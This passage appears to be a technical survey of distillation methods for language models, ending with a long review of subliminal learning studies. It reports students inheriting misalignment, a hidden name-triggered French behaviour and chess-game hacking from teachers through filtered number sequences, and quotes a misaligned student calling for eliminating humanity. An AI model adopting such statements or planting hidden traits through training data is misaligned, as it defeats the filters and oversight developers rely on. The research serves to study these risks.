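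A limited amount of data can have the same effect as a limited student. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a teacher and student of the same kind, with the same capacity and training method. In some conditions, the student did better than the teacher only with an intermediate number of teacher labels. It learned too little from fewer labels, while more labels gave it enough information to reproduce the teacher's errors too. They point to the same pattern in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, where student language models lost their advantage over their teachers as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew.

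In theory, the gains can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) found that, in one idealised network, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. Leaving constants aside, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that the student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data grows, even if the teacher's doesn't fall at all. These models are far simpler than a language model, and they can't predict which language tasks will produce large gains.

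### Better methods, and how far they carry over

Reward modelling remained difficult for existing methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that two of them spent seven days tuning four such methods on a set of chat preferences, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Their best PGR was 23%. A team of nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 97%.

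Several of the agents' methods relied on the large model's own judgements. One, which reached 78%, estimated how often the teacher was wrong on each kind of example and combined the teacher's label with the large model's judgement, giving more weight to whichever seemed more reliable. But when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They think they may have measured the large model's judgements badly.

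The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn the PGR each time, so the correct labels still guided their choice of method. People supervising a model on tasks they can't check would not have such a score. But the agents' best method also worked on separate mathematics and programming data, so it wasn't fitted only to the chat preferences.

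### A strong teacher with occasional errors

Most teachers in distillation are stronger than their students, and this changes which errors a student can correct. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analysed linear regression with teachers both weaker and stronger than the student. With a weak or equal teacher, the student benefited by filtering out random errors from the teacher's training. A strong teacher helped the student learn faint patterns that the student couldn't have separated from noise in the original data.

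A student's own knowledge is much less useful against a strong teacher's errors. Consider yes-or-no questions on which the teacher and student make independent mistakes:

| | Weak teacher | Strong teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher is right | 60% | 95% |
| Student would be right by itself | 80% | 70% |
| Only the student is right | 32% | 3.5% |
| Only the teacher is right | 12% | 28.5% |

The student is right in 73% of its disagreements with the weak teacher but only 11% of those with the strong one. A term that encourages the student to keep its own answers would therefore help with the weak teacher and do a lot of harm with the strong one.

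A student can still learn to avoid a teacher's random errors. If a strong teacher solves 1,000 addition problems and gets 50 wrong through unrelated slips, only the 950 correct answers follow a consistent rule, so a student trained on all 1,000 can learn to add correctly. But if the teacher always forgets to carry in one situation, its wrong answers also follow a rule, and the student will probably learn it. Even when the errors are random, the student can beat this teacher by at most five percentage points, and a small student may lose more than that through its own mistakes.

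A developer can also try to remove the errors before training. This is easy when a program can check the answers, although Guha and colleagues found that doing so hardly affected students' scores. For other tasks, *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that predicts from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is correct. The student then trains only on the labels predicted to be most reliable. Training the network requires some correct labels and a teacher that the developer can run and examine.

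## Students that outscore a strong teacher

A strong teacher makes few random errors for a student to average out, and if the student does get ahead, on-policy distillation pulls it back towards the teacher. In 2026 several groups changed the training target so that it goes beyond matching the teacher.

### Exaggerating what the teacher learned

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, started by rewriting on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning. Let T(y) and S(y) be the teacher's and student's probabilities for a whole answer y. As with single tokens, minimising reverse KL means maximising the average of this difference over the answers the student writes:

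log T(y) − log S(y)

We can pick any third model as a reference, call its probability R(y), and subtract log R(y) from both terms without changing the result:

log(T(y) / R(y)) − log(S(y) / R(y))

The term on the left acts as a reward. It is high for answers that the teacher finds more likely than the reference does. The term on the right averages out to the reverse KL between the student and the reference, so it is a penalty for moving away from the reference. R cancels out, which means that the choice of reference makes no difference in ordinary distillation. It starts to matter when we multiply the reward by a factor λ:

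λ · log(T(y) / R(y)) − log(S(y) / R(y))

This is the same kind of problem as the one behind DPO, and it has the same kind of solution. With Z again making the probabilities add up to 1, the ideal student is

S(y) = R(y) · (T(y) / R(y))^λ / Z

When λ is 1, the student matches the teacher. When λ is between 0 and 1, the student lies between the reference model and the teacher. When λ is above 1, the student continues past the teacher in the same direction, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation. They call the resulting method ExOPD.

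Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the reference picks the right one 40% of the time and the teacher 60%. With λ = 1.5:

right: 0.40 · (0.60 / 0.40)^1.5 ≈ 0.73

wrong: 0.60 · (0.40 / 0.60)^1.5 ≈ 0.33

Dividing by the sum gives the right answer a target of about 69%. If training had instead lowered the teacher's probability for the right answer from 60% to 40%, the same formula would give a target of about 31%, because it contains no information about which answer is correct. The formula helps only if training mostly improved the teacher and further change in the same direction would improve it more.

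### Merging specialists into one student

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make two specialists from Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, one in mathematics and one in programming. They then trained the original model with both as teachers. The table shows average scores on four mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
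| Original model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist in that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student fine-tuned on the specialists' answers | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Student after plain on-policy distillation | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Student after ExOPD | 47.7 | 62.0 |

The ExOPD student, trained with a factor of 1.25, beat the relevant specialist on all seven tests. In earlier trials with one teacher, a factor of 1.5 sometimes made training unstable and lowered the scores. The students' answers also grew longer as the factor increased.

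These leads are small, and the students may have won only because the teacher hadn't finished learning. To check this, the researchers gave the mathematics specialist another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its score to 46.9. A student that learned from the original specialist alone, using ExOPD for 50 steps, scored 48.0. But when the researchers trained new specialists for 1,200 steps, the mathematics specialist scored 51.9, its ExOPD student 52.2 and the merged student 52.5. Longer reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score more than extrapolation did, and extrapolation added little after it. In programming, the students still led by about 1.2 points.

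Some of the lead may also come from how the models picked their tokens. If the reference gave every answer the same probability, a factor of 1.25 would have the same effect as sampling whole answers from the teacher at a temperature of 0.8, which needs no training. Yang and colleagues tested every model at temperature 1. The ExOPD student's predictions were more varied during training than those of the plainly distilled student, which is some evidence against this explanation. Testing the specialists at a lower temperature would show how much of the lead remains.

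In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) used ExOPD where no better teacher was available. Their models, like Instella-MoE, use only a few of their sub-networks for each token. They made a copy that uses more sub-networks per token, repaired it by distillation from the original, and improved it with reinforcement learning. They then used ExOPD to pass the improvement back to the original, which often outscored the copy. This method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 6.5 points.

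Merging has other difficulties that a larger reward doesn't solve. Song and Zheng describe Open-MOPD, a project in which about a fifth of the prompts were for instruction following. Those prompts supplied only 1% of the tokens that the teachers scored, because answers in mathematics and programming were much longer. Balancing the number of tokens corrected this.

Teachers can also give the same answer very different probabilities. A student trained to match several teachers with forward KL moves toward the average of their probabilities, while one trained with reverse KL moves toward the geometric mean. If one specialist gives an answer a probability of 0.50 and another gives it 0.001, the average is 0.25 but the geometric mean is about 0.02, before rescaling. With reverse KL, a low probability from one teacher can therefore almost eliminate an answer that another teacher considers likely.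 Xiaomi avoids this problem by sending each prompt to one specialist.

### A larger teacher needs a different reference

Yang and colleagues also used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to teach two smaller models, but neither came close to the teacher's average of 59.7 on the four mathematics competitions. Plain on-policy distillation raised a 4B student's average from 15.4 to 42.6, and ExOPD raised it to 45.3. A 1.7B student improved from 8.8 to 23.1 with plain distillation and to 25.4 with ExOPD.

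In these runs, the reference was the student's own starting version. The ratio of teacher to reference then mixes two things: what the teacher gained from its later training, and every other difference between a large model and a small one. Suppose the teacher gives the word "Therefore" a probability of 0.40 at some point, just as it did before its reinforcement learning, while the small student gives it 0.10. The reward for the word is ln(0.40 / 0.10) ≈ 1.39, and ExOPD exaggerates it, although the teacher's reinforcement learning had no effect on that word. If the reference is instead the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, the reward is zero. The student still learns to say "Therefore" about as often as the teacher, because the ExOPD objective is the same as plain distillation plus an extra reward:

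(λ − 1) · log(T(y) / R(y))

The researchers couldn't get an earlier checkpoint of the 30B teacher, so they tested this with their own 4B specialists and a 1.7B student. Using the 4B model from before reinforcement learning as the reference gave better results than using the student, in both mathematics and programming. But this requires running a second large model during training, and developers often don't release checkpoints from before reinforcement learning.

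Later experiments suggest that the wrong reference can make ExOPD worse than plain distillation. When Fang and colleagues used ExOPD to train a 1.7B Qwen3 student with a 7B teacher from Xiaomi's MiMo family, the student averaged 44.4, compared with 50.7 under plain distillation. With Qwen3 teachers, ExOPD did better than plain distillation. Models from different families probably differ in many ways unrelated to skill, and ExOPD exaggerates those differences too.

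### Reinforcing what the student has learned

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares a teacher's and a student's log-probabilities on 8,192 answers to mathematics problems. The gap between them averaged 1.23 on tokens of style, such as connecting phrases and formatting, and 0.35 on numbers, operators and mathematical terms. The size of the gap sets the strength of the update, so plain distillation makes its largest updates on individual style tokens. This imbalance is less serious because there were about eight times as many mathematical tokens, which together made up around twice as much of the total gap as the style tokens.

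SD-OPD (Student-Delta On-Policy Distillation) measures how much the student has changed since pre-training. Let S, B and T be the probabilities that the student, its pre-trained base model and the teacher give a token. The strength of the update is log(S / B). The teacher affects only whether the update is used, because the token is skipped unless log(T / S) has the same sign as log(S / B). The table shows three cases, leaving out a step that subtracts the average change at each position.

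| Base | Student | Teacher | log(S / B) | log(T / S) | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +1.10 | +0.15 | +1.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +1.10 | −0.41 | none |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.69 | −0.22 | −0.69 |

In the first row, plain distillation would give the token a weak push of 0.15, while SD-OPD gives it a strong one. In the second, the student already gives the token a higher probability than the teacher does. Plain distillation would lower that probability, but SD-OPD leaves it alone. This may partly explain why an SD-OPD student can outscore its teacher.

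The researchers recalculated these numbers after every round of training, which proved essential. With a 4B teacher and a 1.7B student, SD-OPD averaged 52.6 on six mathematics tests. When they kept using the student's initial changes, the average fell to 34.5, below the 42.9 from plain distillation. When they ignored the teacher and used every update, the student began to write answers of 5 to 13 tokens and scored zero on all six tests. The method therefore needs the teacher's agreement, even though the teacher supplies only a yes or no for each token.

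The next table shows average scores on the same six tests with a 30B teacher, which scored 73.82.

| Student | Before training | Plain distillation | ExOPD | SD-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.02 | 43.15 | 44.97 | 53.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.07 | 62.79 | 67.10 | 70.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.03 | 65.74 | 67.04 | 76.11 |

Only the 8B student trained with SD-OPD outscored the teacher. The size difference is also less impressive than it looks, because the teacher uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while the student uses all 8 billion.

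The student may also have been more capable than its initial score of 37 suggests, since the researchers ran it with its reasoning mode off. In *Solving Without Stopping*, a study of smaller students, Qwen3-8B averaged 59.5% on three mathematics tests without reasoning and 85.7% with it. In Fang and colleagues' 1.7B student, the words that had become more likely since pre-training included "suppose", "maybe", "try" and "strategy", which are typical of long reasoning. SD-OPD strengthens such changes where the teacher's predictions agree with them, so the 8B student, like Patiño and colleagues' student, may mainly have learned to use its reasoning habits with the mode off. That would still be a useful result, but the method would then help less with a student that had no earlier training in reasoning.

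### Distilling first, then practising

A simpler way for a student to outscore its teacher is to continue training without the teacher after distillation, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward then depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the teacher's score no longer limits the student's.

Distillation makes this practice more productive. If it raises a student's success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one correct solution in 16 attempts rises from 15% to about 81%.

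Reinforcement learning after distillation removes the limit set by the teacher, but it doesn't give a small model the capacity to exceed that limit. JustRL-1.5B was made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest R1 student. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 20.9% on AIME 2024 to 2026 before this training and 39.3% after it. The score nearly doubled but remained far below R1's 79.8% on AIME 2024.

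Song and Zheng describe several studies of how to combine distillation and reinforcement learning. In one, *Sequential Beats Joint*, distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better on logic tasks than using both at once, though the advantage was smaller or absent in mathematics. A teacher can give high scores to tokens in a wrong answer, so the two signals can conflict when a developer uses them together.

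The best way to prepare a student for reinforcement learning may also differ from the best way to raise its score immediately. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), distillation brought only a small gain by itself but a larger one after reinforcement learning. Reverse KL gave better scores before reinforcement learning, while forward KL gave better scores after it on 14 of 20 tasks. This may be because forward KL preserves more varied answers that reinforcement learning can build on, but the study doesn't establish this. The comparison also leaves out the cost of distillation, so it doesn't show that a developer with a fixed budget should distil first.

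### New problems or more reliable success

A higher score can mean that the student solves new problems, or that it succeeds more often on problems it could sometimes solve before. The Qwen team and Wang and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the one-attempt success rate to 50% would add 49 points to that rate but only 8 points to the success rate in 256 attempts.

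Cui and colleagues tested DeepSeek's 1.5B student before and after plain on-policy distillation from JustRL-1.5B. Its success rate on a single attempt at AIME 2024 to 2026 problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. The distilled student's advantage shrank as both versions got more attempts, and disappeared at 256. The researchers then gave the original student 768 more attempts at each problem that only the distilled one had solved, and checked the reasoning by hand. After that, no problem remained that only the distilled student could solve.

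Of the 90 problems, the original student solved 73 at least once and the distilled student solved 65. The researchers describe extra attempts only for the original student, so these counts don't prove that distillation made eight problems unsolvable. Distillation improved reliability, raising the success rate on 91% of the problems that the original student could already solve, by an average of 23 points.

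*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports similar results for Qwen3-8B and students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In all 27 combinations of student, training method and test, the distilled student's success rate in one attempt was lower than the original student's in 32 or 48 attempts. This is a weak test, because a student could learn to solve many new problems and still fall short of that rate. Comparing success over many attempts before and after training is a better test, and it showed a clear exception. The share of AIME 2026 problems that the 4B student solved at least once in 48 attempts rose from 40% to 70% (from 12 problems to 21). For the two smaller students trained in reasoning mode on short solutions, more problems went from solved to unsolved than the reverse.

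Even the 4B student's nine extra problems might have been solvable with more attempts. A model that fails 1,000 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Most users won't ask a thousand times, so for them a rise from 0.1% to 50% is as good as a new ability. Whether the ability is new matters more to a developer who plans to repeat the process, because a method that only makes existing successes more reliable will eventually run out of them.

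*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested whether distillation can teach a student something it really couldn't do before. The test used an invented arithmetic in which each operation was a random table that the student had to memorise. The student learned 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, where each step uses the previous result, but it almost always failed when it had to work out two results separately and then combine them.

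Students distilled from a teacher with this skill solved 79.1% of problems with arrangements they had never seen, averaged over four models, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher lacked it. With 32 attempts, the first group solved 88.1%. Students learned few facts from the same training. When the teacher knew five extra tables, they correctly answered only 13.1% of simple questions about them. Students learned much more of this knowledge with forward KL, as we would expect if they rarely chose the correct result by themselves.

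These students had a much clearer gap in their abilities than a model trained on most of the web, so the result shows that distillation can teach a new skill, but not how often it does. The fine-tuning on chains could also have hidden an ability that the original models had. Still, the result rules out the general claim that on-policy distillation only makes existing skills more reliable.

These results don't show what the students that outscored their teachers had learned. Yang and colleagues report only average success in single attempts, as do Fang and colleagues in their main results. SD-OPD also made a 1.7B student's predictions much less varied than plain distillation did, and less varied predictions tend to help more with one attempt than with many. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) found that even plain distillation left students well behind their teacher when both had 16 attempts.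 The 30B teacher may therefore still be able to solve more problems than the 8B student that outscored it.

### Where the student is ahead and where it is behind

If we score each answer as right or wrong, there is a simple way to express the difference between a student and its teacher:

student's score − teacher's score = share only the student gets right − share only the teacher gets right

If a student is right and its teacher wrong on 8% of questions, and the teacher is right and the student wrong on 6%, the student scores two points higher. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this comparison, in which the student's advantage on some examples has to outweigh its deficit on the others. The introduction presents the paper's condition as both necessary and sufficient, but the theorem proves only that it is sufficient. The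 condition requires the advantage to exceed an upper limit on the deficit, so a student whose actual deficit is below that limit can outscore the teacher without meeting the condition.

The condition suggests that a student should copy the teacher only where the teacher is better. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on correct answers and measured the loss of each on every training example. They then set the weight on imitating the teacher to

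student's loss / (student's loss + teacher's loss)

and put the remaining weight on the correct answer. If the student's loss is 3 and the teacher's is 1, imitation gets 75% of the weight. If the losses are the other way round, it gets 25%. To make the teacher easier to follow, they also used checkpoints from earlier in its fine-tuning.

Researchers compared a 3B Llama student with its 8B Llama teacher on six medical tasks. The student scored 0.711 and the teacher 0.667 on a task of finding medical terms in Japanese text. Across the test examples, the student was ahead by a total of 33.3 where it did better and behind by a total of 20.4 where it did worse. Its average over all six tasks was 0.763, slightly below the teacher's 0.773. These figures may overstate the student's performance, because the researchers reported its best checkpoint for each task.

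The same sum shows how much the SD-OPD result depends on the choice of tests. The 8B student was ahead of its teacher on four tests by a total of 20.6 points and behind on two by a total of 6.8, which gives it an average lead of 2.3 points across the six. But MATH-500, one of the tests where it was behind, has 500 problems, and the other five have 160 between them. If every problem counts equally, the teacher is ahead by 0.8 points. Giving each test equal weight is reasonable, because the short competitions are harder and nearly all the models do well on MATH-500, but it means the student beat its teacher at competition problems rather than at mathematics in general.

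## Traits that reach the student unasked: the number-sequence experiments

The measurements so far have mostly concerned abilities that developers wanted a student to learn. A teacher also has preferences, habits and faults that nobody means to pass on. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that deleting every trace of these traits from the training text can fail to keep them out of the student, even when the text contains only numbers. Nature published the study in April 2026.

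### Owls in the numbers

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had three steps:

1. The researchers tell one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loves owls. They then have it continue short lists of numbers, which gives answers such as "285, 574, 384".
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining answers. It never receives the instruction about owls.

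The student then named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. Both students trained on numbers, so the difference must come from the teacher's preference.

Harmful behavior also passed from teacher to student. Fine-tuning a model on program code with security flaws can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a fault researchers call misalignment. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write number sequences and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student trained on the remaining data still became misaligned. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student replied that "the best way to end suffering is by eliminating humanity"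 (Live Science, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*).

The researchers also tried data closer to what developers use. Teachers passed on preferences through program code and misalignment through worked solutions to mathematics problems, even though the team kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

The experiments suggest that the trait did not reach the student through an ordinary hint that the filters missed. The team read many examples by hand and asked language models to identify the trait, but neither method worked reliably. The effect also mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5, which should also have been able to learn from a hint with a general meaning. GPT-4.1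 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher slightly. A single small enough training step on the teacher's outputs will move the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

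A model with only two weights, a and b, shows why. Both start at zero. The model's output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, which also raises its output on number prompts to 1. We then train a student, from the same starting weights, to match that output. The output depends equally on both weights, so a small step might raise each to 0.1, which gives the student a slight preference for owls. By the time the outputs match, both weights are 0.5 and the student has half of the teacher's preference.

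In a different model, the liking for owls might be −a, so matching the same numbers would make the student like owls less. When the student and teacher don't share a starting point, the effect on any particular trait depends partly on chance.

The theorem covers one small training step and doesn't predict how strong the trait will become over a full training run. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the teacher that preferred owls had the same weights as the student, plus an extra instruction. The theorem gives a condition under which the student moves towards the teacher, but it doesn't prove that traits can't pass between models that started with different weights.

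The team also demonstrated the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without seeing any digits or the teacher's scores for the digit classes, whereas Hinton and colleagues' student had learned to recognise 3s from soft targets for other digits.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which parts of being "the same model" matter. They mainly used Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model. Some versions of it started from different random weights, and others were pre-trained on the same text in a different order. They fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal, had them generate number sequences, and trained students on these sequences with many different settings. They trained control students on numbers from the unmodified models.

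They counted a run as an exceedance if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows how often this happened and, for those runs, the median gain in probability over a matching control.

| Teacher and student | Exceedances | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
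| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and pre-training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the weakest of these results is very unlikely to be due to chance. When both starting weights and data order differed, there were 5,010 exceedances, whereas randomly shuffling the labels of treated and control students produced more than 586 only 5% of the time. The median gain of 0.8 points is for only the successful fifth of runs, so the typical gain over all runs was probably smaller. A few gains were much larger, up to 61 points, but the strongest results between different Pythia models often followed long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

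This is compatible with the failures that Cloud and colleagues reported. They used as few as five runs for each pair of models and looked for a reliable increase in how often the student named the animal. A gain of less than a point in one run out of five would not show up in such a test. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students and measured the probability directly. They also used much smaller models without chat training, so the effect may differ in size in GPT models.

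The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, already allows for transfer when the teacher's and student's base models are either identical or "behaviourally matched". Together, the two studies suggest that a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger and more reliable but isn't necessary.

Tang and colleagues also found that a model's ability to pass on a trait is separate from its ability to acquire one. One Pythia-160M checkpoint from late in pre-training passed its preference to later checkpoints better than it acquired one from them. A developer who finds no transfer from model A to model B therefore can't assume there will be none from B to A.

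### What connects a number with an animal

The teacher may pass on a trait simply by writing some numbers more often. Tang and colleagues tested this by counting how often each number came first in 10,000 of the teacher's answers. They then took answers from the unmodified model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. The new sequences had no meaningful order and no relation to the prompt, but students trained on them still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

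In larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect, even though this also preserves the frequencies (Cloud and colleagues; Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*). Models therefore seem to differ in how much the trait depends on frequencies and how much on longer patterns.

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed an explanation for how a number could be linked to an animal. A model has far more tokens than dimensions to represent them, so unrelated tokens can become entangled. Raising the probability of "owl" might also raise that of "087". The teacher would then write "087" more often, and a student that learned to do the same would also become more likely to say "owl".

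Schrodi and colleagues found that traits could transfer without such pairs. However, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) created entanglement deliberately and found that this was enough to produce transfer. Entanglement is therefore one possible route, but not the only one.

Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, which are the tokens where teachers with different favourites would make different choices. These made up about 5% to 18% of the tokens, and leaving them out of training removed most of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found an even stronger concentration, with five tokens per sequence accounting for about 70% of the difference the trait made to token probabilities.

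These findings show that the text carries the trait, but not what the student learns from it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity that shifts its behaviour. Telling a model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector. When the researchers removed the vector while the teacher was writing, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the matching change in a trained student, over half of the preference disappeared.

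This account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the ones that a vector could make the original model favour were mostly the ones that students came to favour. But Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found such a vector only in students whose teachers had been altered with one. Students whose teachers had been given an instruction instead showed no similar change, although they acquired the preference at least as strongly. A single vector may be a good approximation in only some models.

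There is more consistent evidence that many of the connections are accidents of a particular model. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights before copying it to make the teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the trait had travelled through meaningful associations.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They took lists of uniformly random numbers, estimated how learning each number would affect the model's favourite animal, and left the unhelpful ones out of training. This changed the model's reported favourite animal. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between versions of one model started from different random weights. The results are preliminary, and Long and Paulo aren't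 sure why the method works.

### Why some experiments found nothing

Researchers have often had trouble reproducing the effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. Schrodi and colleagues could usually suppress the effect by rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The number of added weights depends on a setting called the rank. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, rank 1 adds 8,000 weights, while full fine-tuning adjusts all 16 million.

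Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire its teacher's trait without LoRA. They trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The students named cats as their favourite animal 87% of the time with rank-1 LoRA and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 sequences, students acquired the preference strongly at every rank and with full fine-tuning. The earlier study had used one learning rate for all ranks, which was far too low for the smallest rank.

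Training on more sequences strengthened the student's preference only if the sequences were new. After 40 passes through 10,000 sequences, the higher-rank students still showed less of the preference than those that had gone twice through 25,800. This is probably because a student with many adjustable weights and little data can memorise each sequence separately, whereas with more data or fewer weights it is easier to learn the teacher's preference, which makes all the sequences slightly unusual. Penalties that keep the weights close to their original values also strengthened the effect, although developers normally use them to prevent unwanted changes.

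### More than a favourite animal

A favourite animal is easy to produce with a one-line instruction. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits that are harder to produce, using teachers and students with the same base model:

- **Counting letters.** They trained a teacher to count letters in a phrase, which it did correctly 95.2% of the time. A student trained on its answers to 11,000 unrelated requests improved from 27.3% to 59.8%.
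- **A hidden trigger.** They trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences did this for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names or no names.
- **Cheating at chess.** They made a third teacher hack the game in every match against a chess program. A student trained on its number sequences tried to hack 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

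The researchers also invented a task unrelated to anything a model could have read. They built a tiny neural network with random weights and trained a teacher to predict its four outputs from four inputs. The teacher explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. Its student, trained on unrelated word lists and answers, explained 38%, compared with 27% for the best simple linear formula. The student learned this only when trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer with four numbers, but the numbers were no better than guesses. A single steering vector matched the successful student's performance on familiar inputs but did much worse on unfamiliar ones, so the student must have learned something more complex.

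Students always acquired less of a trait than the teacher had. The researchers changed the set-up until some of these traits transferred, so the results show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

A student can also learn something different from the teacher's actual trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had mostly learned the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it. But when the topic was owls or the colour crimson, students of teachers that hated it rarely named it as their favourite.

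*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that a teacher that favours emerald can raise its student's probability of naming green more than its probability of naming emerald. In 75.3% of the tests, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's favourite.

### When the student writes the text

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* that misalignment also passes through on-policy distillation, even though the student trains only on its own writing. They made each teacher by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice. The students started from the original Llama and trained on harmless prompts, which covered 29 subjects in one set of runs and were mathematics problems in another.

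The table shows the percentage of the students' test answers that were coherent but harmful, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The original model scored 6.7% and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

| Training | Varied prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Soft targets on the teacher's answers | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

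With varied prompts, on-policy distillation closed 79% of the gap between the original model and its teacher. These prompts asked for the same kinds of help as the test questions, such as advice, so they were much closer to the trait than number sequences are. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the students picked up far less of the trait, but they still gave harmful answers over three times as often as the original model.

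In another test with Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues excluded the student's harmful answers from training, keeping 80% to 85% of its text. The student still became just as misaligned, so training wasn't simply making its rare harmful answers more common.

The token scores suggest how this can happen. Suppose a student writes "This is usually safe" and gives "usually" a probability of 0.30, while a careless teacher gives it 0.36. The score is ln(0.36/0.30) ≈ +0.18, so training makes the reassuring word slightly more likely. The sentence may be acceptable, and a filter that checks only the text can't detect the score, but thousands of such scores can still push the student in the same direction.

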